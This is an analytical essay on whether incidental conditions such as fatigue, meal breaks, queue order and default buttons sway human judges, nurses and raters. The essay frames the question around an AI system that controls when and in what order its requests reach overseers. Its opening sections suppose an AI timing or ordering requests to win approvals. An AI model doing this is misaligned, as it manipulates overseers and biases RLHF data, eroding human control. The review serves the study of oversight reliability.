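# How much an AI could sway its overseers through incidental conditions

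## What an incidental condition is and how its effect is measured

An incidental condition is a feature of the setting in which someone makes a judgment that has no bearing on the merits of the case. Examples include room temperature, the hour of the day and a file's place in a queue. Researchers in psychology, economics and medicine have studied whether such conditions affect the decisions of judges, nurses, radiologists and other professionals, and some have reported large effects. People now also judge the work of AI systems. Companies train these systems partly on human ratings, and AI agents that write software stop to ask people for permission. An AI system that chooses the timing, order or number of its requests controls part of the setting in which people review its work. How much it could gain from that control depends on how much, if at all, incidental conditions affect human judgment.

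An overseer is a person who decides whether to reward, approve, correct or stop the output of an AI system. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight more narrowly, as a deliberate activity in which people assigned by an organisation monitor the system against some benchmark and intervene when something goes wrong, for instance by correcting an output or halting a process. This definition covers both a radiologist who fixes an AI-written report on one patient and a developer who watches a model's accuracy over months.

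The wider definition also includes the paid raters behind reinforcement learning from human feedback, who may not think of themselves as supervising anything. These raters compare two answers from a language model and mark the better one. Developers fit a scoring model to the marks, then train the language model to score highly. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) distinguishes annotation conditions, which are external circumstances such as heat, from the rater's state, which covers mood (irritability, for example), attention and self-regulation. In its model, a rater in state *s* prefers answer *y* to answer *y′* with probability σ(r(*y* | *s*) − r(*y′* | *s*)), where r is the score the rater would give in that state and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The training data reflect this probability averaged over all the states the raters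 were in.

Averaging many labels reduces the error from conditions that vary between raters, such as one being tired and the next cheerful. On an evenly matched pair of answers, 10,000 labels leave a random error of about one verdict in 200, and a million labels leave one in 2,000. But if a condition shared by all raters tips one verdict in a hundred the same way, that error stays at one in a hundred however many labels the company collects. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer this as a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, and they have no data on how big such shifts are.

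### Other ways to move a verdict

A purely incidental condition changes an overseer's surroundings but not their evidence, stakes or options. Most other ways of influencing an overseer change more than the surroundings. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes rational persuasion as supplying facts and sound reasons that the listener can scrutinise, so it works through the merits. Deception deliberately causes false beliefs, and withholding evidence changes what the overseer has to judge from. A bribe leaves the evidence the same but gives the overseer a private stake in the answer, while coercion takes options away.

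The concept closest to an incidental condition is the nudge, a change in how someone lays out a choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of a cafeteria manager who puts the healthier food at eye level. The entry disputes the argument, made by some defenders of nudging, that choosing what goes at eye level cannot be manipulative because something has to go there. Its counterexample is a man on a packed subway car, where some bumping is inevitable, who uses the crush to knock a rival for a job out of the door. An AI system that orders a queue of requests is in a similar position, since some request must come first.

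Whether setting a condition counts as manipulation depends on the theory. On the philosopher Michael Klenk's account, an influencer manipulates someone if it disregards whether its method reveals any reasons to that person, so a scheduler tuned purely for approvals would qualify. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) breaks manipulation into incentives, intent, covertness and harm, and allows that systems may learn to manipulate people without their designers intending it. The choice of theory matters less for measurement, because a hot room should have the same effect on the verdict whether the heat comes from the weather or from a thermostat set to sway the overseer.

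### Some hard cases

A tight deadline is hard to classify. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, hold that an effective overseer needs the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Time pressure can limit the overseer's knowledge, if they have only seconds to answer a warning, and in extreme cases their power to change the outcome, if the override button works only for an instant. A deadline too short for reading the file therefore withholds evidence. A deadline that leaves enough time but makes the reader feel hurried is an incidental condition. Where delay itself does harm, as with a patient who is bleeding, the urgency is part of the merits of the decision.

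Whether a default button counts as an incidental condition depends on why it is the default. Suppose an approval screen opens with "approve" already highlighted. If the highlight reflects a check that found the request safe, it carries information, and the designer is persuading (or deceiving, if no such check took place). If the designer had to highlight something, the highlight is incidental. If refusing takes four extra screens, the designer has made refusing harder. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls that "sludge", and it is better counted as pressure. Real interfaces will often mix all of these, so a clean experiment changes only which button is highlighted.

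A tired reviewer can reasonably ask for less detail. *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2025) uses an economic model in which tiredness increases the effort needed to take in information. On that model, a tired person who reads less and relies more on prior expectations is behaving sensibly. The tiredness is an incidental condition, but the shorter summary is a change in the evidence. If the summary omits a line that mattered, the missing evidence causes the damage, even though the reviewer asked for the cut. The effect of tiredness itself is whatever would remain if the reviewer had the full file.

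### Rates, points and margins of error

The baseline rate is how often a decision goes a given way under ordinary conditions, and a reported effect is hard to interpret without it. Heyes and Saberian (2019), in *Temperature and Decisions*, reported that an extra 10°F outdoors reduced decisions favourable to asylum applicants in US immigration courts by 6.55 percent. Their underlying estimate was a fall of 1.075 percentage points, which Roodman (2025) sets beside the headline figure in *Opinion on the Replication Debate over Heyes and Saberian (2019)*. A percentage point is the difference between two percentages. The 6.55 percent is that difference divided by the baseline, so the baseline must have been 1.075 / 0.0655, or about 16.4 percent. Out of 1,000 cases, grants would fall from 164 to about 153. A reader who mistook 6.55 percent for 6.55 percentage points would think they fell to fewer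 than 100.

The baseline also depends on which cases are included. In *Comment on "Temperature and Decisions"*, Spamann (2022) traced the estimate to coding errors and the choice of sample, and found that applicants had withdrawn or abandoned 27 percent of the cases, so no judge had ruled on them. Excluding those cases while keeping the number of grants the same raises the baseline to about 22 percent. The same relative effect is then roughly 1.5 percentage points.

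Any estimate from a sample has a standard error, which is roughly how far the estimate would typically fall from the true value by chance. The standard error of the 1.075-point estimate was 0.274 points. The 95 percent confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate, here from 0.54 to 1.61 points. If researchers repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95 in 100 such intervals would contain the true value. People usually call a result statistically significant when this interval excludes zero. A narrow interval around zero is evidence that any effect is small, while a wide one is little evidence for or against an effect.

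Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of cases. In Spamann's tables, the standard error is 0.36 for about 139,000 asylum decisions and 0.14 for about 695,000, close to the drop expected from a fivefold increase in cases. The confidence interval accounts only for chance variation, not for data errors such as matching a court to the wrong city's weather.

### Discrimination and threshold

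The same change in a rate can come from a change in the reviewer's discrimination or in the reviewer's threshold. Signal detection theory, a framework from the psychology of perception, separates the two. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) summarizes the theory. Each case presents the reviewer with some amount of evidence, which tends to be greater when the case has a fault, and the reviewer acts once the evidence passes a threshold. Discrimination is how well the reviewer tells cases with a fault from cases without, which in the theory is the distance between the average evidence in each group. A threshold shift changes how much evidence the reviewer requires but does not change discrimination.

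Suppose a reviewer checks 100 pieces of AI-written code, 50 faulty and 50 sound. In each group, the strength of the signs of a fault follows a bell curve, and the two averages are two standard deviations apart (a standard deviation is the usual measure of spread). The reviewer's threshold for rejecting code is midway between the averages. Some condition then raises that threshold by half a standard deviation, so the reviewer needs stronger signs of a fault before rejecting anything.

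| Signs of a fault | Cases | Of these, faulty | Rejections before the shift | Rejections after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 38 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Just below the old threshold | 12 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Just above the old threshold | 12 | 7 | 12 | 0 |
| Strong | 38 | 35 | 38 | 38 |
| All | 100 | 50 | 50 | 38 |

Twelve verdicts change, all on borderline cases. The reviewer still rejects the 38 pieces with strong signs of a fault. Real people are less consistent, so a real shift would also change a few verdicts on clearer cases. Before the shift, the reviewer caught 42 of the 50 faulty pieces and wrongly rejected 8 sound ones. Afterwards, the reviewer catches 35 and wrongly rejects 3.

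Suppose instead that discrimination falls, leaving the two groups only one standard deviation apart, with the threshold still midway between them. The reviewer again catches 35 of the 50 faulty pieces, but now wrongly rejects 15 sound ones. The share of faults caught is 70 percent in both cases, so that figure alone cannot distinguish them. Skinner and Giesbrecht make this criticism of much of the research on long monitoring tasks, where false alarms are often too rare to count.

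An effect measured in a court that grants one case in six can't safely be carried over to a screen where people approve nearly everything, whether it is stated in percentage points or in relative terms. Suppose the cases form a single bell-shaped population and the threshold for rejection rises by half a standard deviation. A rejection rate of 50 percent then falls to 31, a rate of 16 percent falls to 7, and a rate of 2 percent falls to about half a percent. As the baseline rate drops, the effect shrinks in percentage points but grows in relative terms.

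Experiments have found threshold shifts without a clear change in discrimination. In *You shall not pass*, a study of people checking identity cards, the rarity of fakes shifted the checkers' threshold but had no detectable effect on discrimination. Rarity is not wholly incidental, though, since a checker who knows that fakes are rare has some reason to want stronger evidence. Being filmed is more clearly incidental. *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search* reports that a camera shifted the threshold, with a p-value of 0.035, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 3.5 times in 100. The p-value for discrimination was 0.068, which does not establish that discrimination was unchanged. The camera's effect on the threshold was also tiny compared with the effect of how often targets appeared.

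### What makes evidence strong or weak

The most common problem in field data is confounding, where a third factor affects both the condition and the outcome, making it look as if one causes the other. If a clinic books its simple cases in the morning, its doctors will appear to decide differently in the afternoon whether or not they are tired. Andersson and colleagues, who studied nurses on a Swedish telephone advice line, gave up on comparing times of day largely because the mix of patients changes during the day.

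Random assignment of cases removes the problem, because no kind of case then goes systematically to tired reviewers. On the Swedish line, the calls that come in at a given moment reach the nurses on duty more or less at random, and morning and afternoon shifts overlap, so a nurse near the end of a shift and one who has just started draw from the same callers. Near-random assignment also helps to separate threshold from discrimination. *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* applies it to radiologists who look for pneumonia, and attributes a large part of the variation in their diagnosis rates to skill, whereas standard methods assume that only preferences differ. A larger sample can't replace random assignment, because if the cases are confounded, it only makes a biased estimate more precise.

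Flexible analysis is harder to spot from outside. Roodman retells a 1957 joke with a serious purpose, in which a scientist named Cole analysed 120 hourly readings of a unicorn's metabolism that were actually random numbers. The readings showed no clear pattern when averaged over a 24-hour day, but Cole then thought of the moon, tried a 23-hour cycle, smoothed the result, and found a rhythm that peaked at 3am. He had a respectable reason for each step. Someone who runs 20 independent tests on noise has a 64 percent chance of getting at least one "significant" result at the usual 5 percent level, and may report that one without meaning to deceive anyone.

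The best protection is a plan that researchers fix before they see the results. In a registered report, a journal reviews the plan and commits to publishing the study whatever the results. For their registered report, Andersson and colleagues used 203,100 earlier judgments to choose fair comparisons, and the journal accepted their hypotheses, tests and standard of proof in May 2024, before the main analysis.

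The journal's commitment also guards against publication bias, the tendency for striking results to be published while null results are not. This bias can exaggerate real effects as well as produce false ones. Suppose a condition moves decisions by half a point, and every study of it has a standard error of half a point. An estimate then needs to reach about one point to count as significant, so if journals print only significant findings, every printed estimate in the right direction will be about double the true effect or more. This can happen without any researcher doing anything wrong. Roodman therefore puts little weight on placebo tests, such as checking that yesterday's weather does not predict today's rulings, because a chance result would usually pass them too. A result that reappears in a new sample is much harder to attribute to chance.

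## Meal breaks and the Israeli parole study

The best-known evidence that an incidental condition can decide a case comes from two Israeli parole boards. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) reported that judges granted about 65 percent of requests at the start of a session and almost none at its end. The rate returned to about 65 percent after a meal break. This pattern became famous as the "hungry judge" effect.

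The study covers 1,112 rulings by eight judges on 50 days over ten months. The judges sat on two parole boards that served four prisons and handled about 40 percent of Israel's parole requests. On each board, a criminologist and a social worker advised the judge. Most requests (78 percent) were for parole, and the rest asked for a change of terms, such as the removal of a tracking device or a move to another prison. A judge heard between 14 and 35 cases a day, spent about six minutes on each, and learned the details of a case only when the prisoner came in.

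Two meals divided the day into three sessions, and the judge chose when to stop for them. The morning snack, a sandwich and fruit, began around ten o'clock and took 38 minutes on average. Lunch began between 12:46 and 2:10 and took 57 minutes.

Judges granted 36 percent of the requests in the sample. The study counts the other 64 percent as rejections, but nearly half of these were cases that the judge postponed for later review, on average by about a month. Many prisoners counted as rejected at the end of a session therefore faced a delay of about a month and might still get parole.

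Danziger and colleagues also fitted a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes. It adjusted for each judge's general leniency and for the prisoner's crime, earlier prison terms, time served, rehabilitation plan, sex and ethnicity. Early cases still had an advantage. In one version of the model, each further case that day multiplied the odds of a grant by about 0.92, so a 36 percent chance would fall to about 20 percent after ten more cases. On top of this trend, the added advantage of being early in a session was very large for the first case after lunch but undetectable for the third.

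The researchers suggested decision fatigue as the cause, with rejection as the easy default for a tired judge. Grants took longer than rejections (7.4 minutes against 5.2) and needed longer written verdicts (90 words against 47). The researchers did not claim to have shown that hunger was responsible. Every break combined food with rest and perhaps a better mood, and they had no measure of the judges' mental state. When they included both the number of cases and the minutes elapsed in their model, only the number of cases mattered. That fits poorly with hunger, since people get hungrier with time whether or not they are deciding cases. But the two measures rise together so closely that their effects are hard to separate.

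### Few cases at the end of the curve

The data cover 50 days, so each position in a session has at most about 50 rulings. Even at the first position, a rate of 65 percent across 50 rulings has a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 52 to 78 percent.

Later positions in a session have fewer rulings because only the longer sessions reach them. The morning session averaged 7.8 cases but ranged from 2 to 28, and the session before lunch averaged 11.4 and ranged from 2 to 25. The study's graph omits the last 5 percent of each session's data for this reason, but its final points probably still rest on only a few rulings each, as Glöckner (2016) points out in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*. If one of them rests on five rulings and the true rate of grants stayed at 36 percent throughout, all five would still be rejections about one time in nine.

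So a zero at the end of the curve is weak evidence that a prisoner's real chance was near zero. The small number of late cases doesn't explain the whole decline, though, because the downward trend across all positions in the session was statistically significant. A bigger worry is that a judge reaches a fourteenth case before the break mainly when the cases are quick, and quick cases are mostly rejections.

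### Prisoners without lawyers

The study supports a causal effect of breaks only if the order of cases was unrelated to their merits. Danziger and colleagues gave several reasons to think it was. Cases came up in the order the prisoners' lawyers arrived, with rare exceptions. The lawyers waited in a room from which they could not see the proceedings and left by another door, so they could not learn that rulings were more favorable after a break. When the researchers surveyed lawyers and board members, none seemed aware of this pattern. The seriousness of the crime, the time served and the other recorded features of the cases also did not change abruptly at the breaks.

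Those recorded features did not include whether the prisoner had a lawyer. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard pointed this out in a 2011 reply in the same journal, after interviewing people involved in the hearings, including a panel judge. *Beware the Lure of Narratives* (Chatziathanasiou, 2022) summarizes their findings. The board tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and within each session, prisoners without lawyers usually went last. These prisoners made up about a third of cases and won 15 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for prisoners with lawyers. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard also suspected that lawyers with several clients presented their strongest case first.

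Their figures limit how much of the reported fall the lack of lawyers can explain. Even if every prisoner at the start of a session had a lawyer and no prisoner at the end had one, the grant rate would fall from 35 percent to 15 percent. That 20-point drop is about a third of the reported fall.

Danziger and colleagues replied that their conclusions stood. They denied that the order of cases depended on the prison, though they had data on the prison for only five of the 50 days. They said that too few lawyers had several clients on the same day to affect the results. They also added legal representation to their models and reported that case order and the meal break still predicted the ruling in every model.

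This answers the claim that representation explains the whole effect of case order, because the effect would then have disappeared. It does not show how large the remaining effect is, since the authors did not report whether it had shrunk. Glöckner thinks it unlikely that the size stayed the same. A yes-or-no variable for having a lawyer is also a crude measure of case strength. If stronger cases tended to come first among the prisoners with lawyers, that difference would still appear in the model as an effect of case order.

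### A judge who watches the clock

Even a random case order would not prove that fatigue or hunger affected the rulings. Glöckner showed this by simulating a judge who never gets tired or hungry and who decides every case on its merits. The judge has a rough time limit for each session and estimates how long the next case will take, perhaps from the thickness of the file. If the next case won't fit, the judge takes the break and hears that case first afterward.

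A simplified example shows how this produces a decline. In the example, a session lasts 20 minutes, a grant takes 8 minutes and a rejection takes 5. One request in three deserves a grant, and the cases arrive in random order.

The first two cases always fit, since even two grants take only 16 minutes. What happens next depends on what they were:

- After two grants, four minutes remain and nothing fits.
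- After a grant and a rejection, seven minutes remain, which is enough for a rejection but not for a grant.
- After two rejections, ten minutes remain and either kind fits.

A fourth case fits only if it and the first three are all rejections. Every grant that doesn't fit becomes the first case of the next session. Over many sessions, the rates settle as follows.

| Place in session | Rulings per 1,000 sessions | Of these, grants | Share granted |
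|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000 | 494 | 49% |
| Second | 1,000 | 333 | 33% |
| Third | 669 | 112 | 17% |
| Fourth | 150 | 0 | 0% |

The share of requests granted falls from about half to nothing and recovers after each break, even though this judge grants exactly a third of all requests and would have ruled the same way on each of them at any hour. The pattern appears because the verdict affects how long a case takes, and therefore where it falls in the session.

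Glöckner's own simulation used 10,000 cases, 36 percent of them grants, and a session limit of 60 minutes. In the main version, case times followed bell curves around the real averages of 7.37 minutes for grants and 5.21 minutes for rejections, with a standard deviation of 2 minutes. With 15 minutes left in the session, practically every case still fit. With five minutes left, only 12 percent of grants and 46 percent of rejections fit, so grants made up only about 13 percent of the cases the judge could still start. The simulated grant rate began at around 45 percent and fell steeply towards zero.

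The size of this fall depends heavily on how much the times vary. In the real data, the standard deviation was about 5 minutes for both kinds of ruling. Glöckner chose the smaller figure to avoid negative times, and also ran a version with a skewed distribution whose spread is closer to the real one. He reports a similar pattern in that version, but many of its grants are also short. With two minutes left, 11 percent of the grants and 18 percent of the rejections would fit, so about a quarter of the cases that fit would be grants. With those settings, the expected grant rate never falls below a quarter, however little time remains, and any zero at the end of the curve must come from small numbers of cases. A fall from about 45 percent to 25 percent is still large for a judge with no weakness, but it is less than a third of the fall seen in the parole boards' rulings.

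The judge in these simulations needs some foresight, but Danziger and colleagues had said that the real judges knew nothing about the next case. Glöckner therefore simulated a judge who stops once a case has run past the limit. The decline disappeared, but it returned, at about 15 points, when he dropped the last 5 percent of each session's rulings and let each ruling depend slightly on the one before. Dropping the end of a session removes the case that ran past the limit, which is more likely than average to be long and therefore a grant. This part of the argument is less secure because Danziger and colleagues mention the cut only when describing their graphs, and they say they made it to remove positions in the session with few cases. They may have cut the highest positions from the pooled data instead of trimming the end of each day's session.

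Glöckner acknowledges that the real rate began the day at about 65 percent, well above anything in his simulations, and that judges are unlikely to have carried many cases over from a previous day. He estimates that time management could explain a fall of between 15 and 45 percentage points. He could not check this on the actual rulings because the people who gave Danziger and colleagues access to the data did not let them share it.

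### What a better test needs

To settle the question, a court would have to randomize the order of cases and fix in advance the case after which the judge takes a break. Randomizing the order would not be enough, since Glöckner's cases were already in random order. If the judge in the small example always heard exactly three cases, the rate would be a third at every position.

Some workplaces come closer to assigning cases at random than parole boards do. *Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue* examines decisions by credit officers at a bank, where an electronic system randomly assigned loan applications among officers of the right seniority. The officers could not choose which application came next. The researchers also tested whether the repayment rate varied with the time of day of the decision, which would have suggested that riskier applications came in at particular hours.

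Experiments can also avoid the problem. Chatziathanasiou points to one by Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn, who gave real judges a fictitious case and controlled everything the judges knew about it. They studied how irrelevant facts about the defendant influenced the judges, but the same method would work for comparing judges before and after lunch.

### Hungry judges as an argument for AI

The parole study has had most of its influence outside psychology. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who had edited the paper for the journal, retold it in his bestseller *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. By October 2021, the study had 1,415 citations on Google Scholar. Chatziathanasiou, a legal scholar, found that writing about AI in the courts commonly cites it. When critics object that a risk-scoring program may be biased, its defenders answer that human judges are biased too, and hunger is their standard example.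 The economist Jennifer Doleac, for instance, made this reply in a 2017 essay.

Chatziathanasiou's first complaint about the argument is that it distorts the comparison between people and machines. Software for assessing defendants has its own problems, such as inputs that correlate with race, code that outsiders can't inspect, and judges who trust the score too much even after a warning. Whether those risks are worth taking depends on how bad the present system is, and almost any program looks better than a judge whose parole decisions depend on the time of lunch. If Israel had handed these decisions to an algorithm because of the study, it would have taken on new risks to solve a problem that may not exist. Chatziathanasiou calls this selective framing "problem gerrymandering".

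The other complaint is that the study could weaken trust in the courts, which depend on public support for their independence. German far-right populists have already cited it to demand a funding "diet" for the judiciary and harsher sentences.

Chatziathanasiou's argument does not depend on judges being free of bias, and he accepts that human error may be a good reason to use automated aids in some cases. But he also concludes that there is no hungry judge effect, which is a stronger claim than the evidence he discusses allows. Weinshall-Margel, Shapard and Glöckner showed that other causes could have produced much of the pattern, so the effect of meals is unproven and its size is unknown. Fears about AI call for the same caution, because someone who took the original curve at face value would conclude that a system able to choose when its requests reach a judge would have almost complete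 control over the verdict.

### How large an effect is still possible

The size of the reported effect is a good reason to doubt that a psychological mechanism caused all of it, though a smaller psychological effect is still possible. Psychologists often measure an effect as the gap between two averages in standard deviations, written *d*. Glöckner converts a fall from 65 percent to 5 into a *d* of 1.96, more than double the usual threshold for a large effect. The psychologist Daniel Lakens compared it to the difference in height between young Dutch men and women. He argued that if hunger affected people's minds this much, society would fall into minor chaos late every morning, or would long ago have organised itself around the problem.

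Subtracting the other explanations from the reported fall of about 65 percentage points gives a rough upper limit on the effect of meals and fatigue. Time management with realistic variation in case lengths could account for about 20 points, and the placing of prisoners without lawyers for up to 20 more. These two figures can't strictly be added, but together they would leave about 25 points. Some of that remainder could also come from any tendency of lawyers to present strong cases first, and from the small number of cases at the end of each session.

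Laboratory studies of mental depletion suggest a much smaller effect. Glöckner cites estimates, corrected for publication bias, that range from a *d* of −0.10 to 0.25. A replication by 23 laboratories with 2,142 participants found a *d* of 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero. A *d* of 0.04 would lower the boards' average grant rate of 36 percent by less than 2 percentage points, and a *d* of 0.25 would lower it by about 10. As Glöckner allows, a morning of parole hearings may well be more draining than a laboratory task, so these figures could be too low for a court. Still, a fair working range for the difference between the first and last case of a session is zero to 10 percentage points, and the true figure is more likely near the bottom of that range.

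## Fatigue and time on task

The parole study could not separate tiredness from the order in which cases reached the judge. Studies of other workplaces allow better comparisons, but "fatigue" in them can mean at least three different things. Decision fatigue is the hypothesis that making many decisions leads people towards easier or default choices. The vigilance decrement means that people detect fewer rare targets the longer they spend on a monitoring task, and it can set in even when they have had almost nothing to decide. Lack of sleep depends on how long someone has been awake and on the hour of the night.

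Each of these should produce a different mistake. A nurse with decision fatigue will probably refer more callers to a doctor to be safe. A radar operator whose vigilance has dropped will probably miss submarines. Someone who has worked all night will probably get worse at telling a sick patient from a healthy one. A fifteen-minute break should help the nurse and the radar operator, but it won't replace a night's lost sleep.

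### The theory that self-control runs out

The older explanation of decision fatigue is the psychologist Roy Baumeister's strength model, which treats self-control as a limited resource. In this model, using self-control leaves people with less of it for the next task, a state psychologists call ego depletion. In the usual experiment, half the participants do a demanding task and the other half do an easy version of it. Everyone then does the same second task, which also takes self-control.

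Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016), in *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications, and Sifting Signal from Noise*, recall that their own meta-analysis, which pooled earlier results, had put the effect at a *d* of 0.62. Another team then found signs that small studies had inflated this figure, and its corrected estimate was close to zero. In *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect*, Hagger, Chatzisarantis and colleagues had 23 laboratories run one standard protocol on just over 2,100 people. They found a *d* of 0.04, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.15, well below 0.62.

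The main objection to *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect* is that its first task may not have drained anybody. In the original version of the task, people cross out every letter *e* on a page until it becomes a habit, and then have to override the habit under more complicated rules. Dang (2016) pointed out in a commentary that the 23 laboratories used the complicated rules without first building the habit.

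Later projects used other tasks. *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (2021) gave 36 laboratories a choice of two procedures and found a nonsignificant *d* of 0.06 among 3,531 people. *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* (2021) began with the Stroop task, in which people name the ink color of a word that spells a different color. Its 12 laboratories found a small but significant *d* of 0.10, or 0.16 without the participants who might have been answering at random.

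So the effect may be real, but it is at most a quarter of the original estimate. On a decision that goes each way half the time, a *d* of 0.10 moves the rate by about 4 percentage points. These were short laboratory tasks, though, and a working day is much longer.

### Swedish nurses at the end of a shift

Andersson and colleagues studied nurses on a Swedish telephone advice line using the economic model described earlier, in which tiredness makes information harder to take in. This model does not require the idea of a draining resource. When a caller reports chest pain, a rested nurse keeps asking questions until another answer is unlikely to be worth the effort. A tired nurse stops sooner, so the urgency rating stays closer to what the nurse expected of such calls at the start. The researchers could not observe that expectation, so they used the nurse's personal default, the rating that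 the nurse most often gives to that type of call.

They preregistered two hypotheses. The first was that tired nurses would choose their personal default more often. The second was that tired nurses would give higher urgency ratings, because sending a caller to a doctor is the safe answer when a serious illness seems unlikely but ruling it out would take more questions.

Nurses on this line rate each call on a five-step scale from "wait" to "immediately". They handle about 21 calls in a typical shift of six to eight hours, with little time in between. The new data covered 231,076 calls and 174 nurses, but the main tests used only the few thousand calls that allowed a fair comparison. Some of these came on weekday afternoons, when the morning and afternoon shifts overlap. By then the morning nurses had worked for 6.5 hours on average and taken about 26 calls, while the afternoon nurses had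 worked for about half an hour and taken four. The other calls came just before or after a break of 8 to 40 minutes, in runs of at least five calls on each side of the break, with no more than five minutes between calls in a run.

| Comparison | Outcome | Effect of being more tired | 95 percent interval | Bayes factor for no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of shift against start | Personal default | Odds multiplied by 1.07 | 0.94 to 1.20 | 67 |
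| End of shift against start | Urgency | 0.05 standard deviations higher | −0.002 to 0.10 | 22 |
| Before break against after | Personal default | Odds multiplied by 0.91 | 0.77 to 1.06 | 26 |
| Before break against after | Urgency | 0.04 standard deviations lower | −0.10 to 0.02 | 48 |

A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predicted the data. A factor of 22 for no effect means the results were 22 times more likely if tiredness makes no difference than if it changes decisions in the predicted direction. It does not mean "no effect" is 22 times more likely to be true, because that also depends on how likely it seemed beforehand. Someone who was 75 percent sure of decision fatigue (odds of 3 to 1) should end up about 12 percent sure (3 to 22).

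The factor also depends on the effect sizes assumed under the rival hypothesis. Andersson and colleagues used a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 10. The urgency scale only runs from 0 to 4, so more than two-thirds of that curve covered effects larger than the whole scale. Including so many impossible values makes "no effect" look better by comparison.

This matters most for the urgency ratings at the end of a shift, where the estimate was positive and almost significant. If the rival hypothesis is instead that effects are modest, mostly below 0.4 standard deviations, a rough recalculation from the published estimate and its standard error changes the factor from 22 against an effect to about 1.4 in favor of one, which is practically no evidence either way. The same recalculation still favors "no effect" by a factor of about 10 or more in both comparisons around breaks,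 because the estimates there are in the opposite direction from the predicted effect.

The intervals are a better guide to what the study rules out. The researchers designed it to detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, and the intervals clearly exclude one that large. After six extra hours of work, the odds of choosing the personal default rose by a fifth at most, which would raise a rate of 50 percent to just under 55 percent. An effect of 0.05 standard deviations, the best estimate for urgency, would raise the share of callers told to get help immediately from about 16 percent to about 17 percent.

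The researchers also looked at two outcomes they had made no predictions about. Nurses consulted a colleague or outside expert about equally often whether tired or fresh. Their calls were slightly shorter at the end of a shift but slightly longer before a break, so tiredness had no consistent effect on how long they spent gathering information.

The result may not hold elsewhere. The nurses work with software that guides them through the symptoms, which may keep their judgments steady when they are tired. The researchers also inferred breaks from gaps between calls, so they may have counted some paperwork as rest, and they never asked the nurses how tired they felt.

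### Clinics where decisions changed during the day

Many clinical studies have reported the opposite. In the best known, Linder and colleagues examined 21,867 primary care visits for respiratory infections. Fox News reported that antibiotic prescriptions were 26 percent more likely in the fourth hour of a shift than in the first. For conditions that should not need antibiotics, the rate rose about 5 percentage points, from about 30 percent at 1 p.m. to close to 35 percent later in the afternoon. That is an increase of about 17 percent in the rate and 26 percent in the odds, so the reported 26 percent is probably a change in odds. Prescribing also rose for infections that do call for antibiotics, which suggests a greater willingness to prescribe more than a poorer sense of which patients needed antibiotics.

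The antibiotic pattern did not reappear in a much larger sample. In *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians*, Gutman, Eskenazi Anoshi and colleagues (2026) analyzed about two million visits to Israeli army clinics. For respiratory infections, doctors prescribed antibiotics at 9.7 percent of visits between 8 and 9 a.m. and 8.8 percent between 4 and 5 p.m. But the share of all visits that ended in sick leave fell from 12.4 to 8.0 percent over the same period. Emergency referrals rose from 2.3 percent in the early morning to 3.0 percent at noon, dipped after lunch, and returned to 3.0 percent by the end of the day.

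Gutman and colleagues attribute these changes to decision fatigue, but they compared times of day without adjusting for why the soldiers had come. A soldier who wakes up with a fever will probably go to the clinic in the morning and is more likely to need sick leave, which could by itself produce the fall.

The study most like the Swedish one is *Clinical decisions and time since rest break* (2019), which covers about 4,000 calls to 150 nurses on Scotland's national helpline, NHS 24. The odds that a nurse would arrange for the caller to see another health professional the same day rose by 5.5 percent (95 percent interval 2.2 to 8.8) with each call since the nurse's last break. From just after one break to just before the next, they rose by 49 percent on average. If nurses referred 50 percent of callers just after a break, that would mean referring about 60 percent just before the next. But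 the number of calls or hours since the start of the shift made no significant difference, which is odd if the cause is an accumulating burden of decisions.

The Scottish rise of 49 percent in the odds is equivalent to about 0.2 standard deviations, while the Swedish estimate around breaks was slightly negative, with an interval whose upper end was 0.02. The Swedish comparison averages several calls on each side of a break, so it would detect only part of a rise like the Scottish one. Even so, the two results are hard to reconcile, and the Swedish one deserves more weight because the researchers specified the test in advance.

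Maier, Powell and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review of the effects of decision fatigue in healthcare professionals*, searched 14,740 records and found 82 relevant works, 72 of them quantitative. Researchers reported a significant effect in 45 percent of the cases where they tested for decision fatigue. If there were no effect and every test were sound, the figure would be about 5 percent. Chance alone therefore does not explain the result, but confounding, publication bias or flexible analysis could.

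In the Swedish data, confounding could easily have been mistaken for a fatigue effect. The share of callers who got the highest urgency rating was 14.8 percent at around 8 a.m., 19.3 percent at 6 p.m. and 21.1 percent at midnight. A researcher who used the hour of the day to measure tiredness could have published this, in good faith, as a large fatigue effect. The effect disappears when the comparison is between tired and fresh nurses taking calls from the same pool of callers at the same time. Andersson and colleagues suspect that the hourly differences come from the changing mix of callers and the opening hours of ordinary clinics.

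The hypothesis is also vague enough to fit many results. Researchers have counted more antibiotic prescriptions, fewer operations, less sick leave and more emergency referrals as signs of decision fatigue, since almost any choice can be described as the easy one after the fact. Maier and colleagues found that studies defined the term inconsistently and measured it poorly. They propose defining it as a tendency to make less effortful decisions as the mental burden of earlier effortful ones builds up, which would at least rule out measuring it by time alone.

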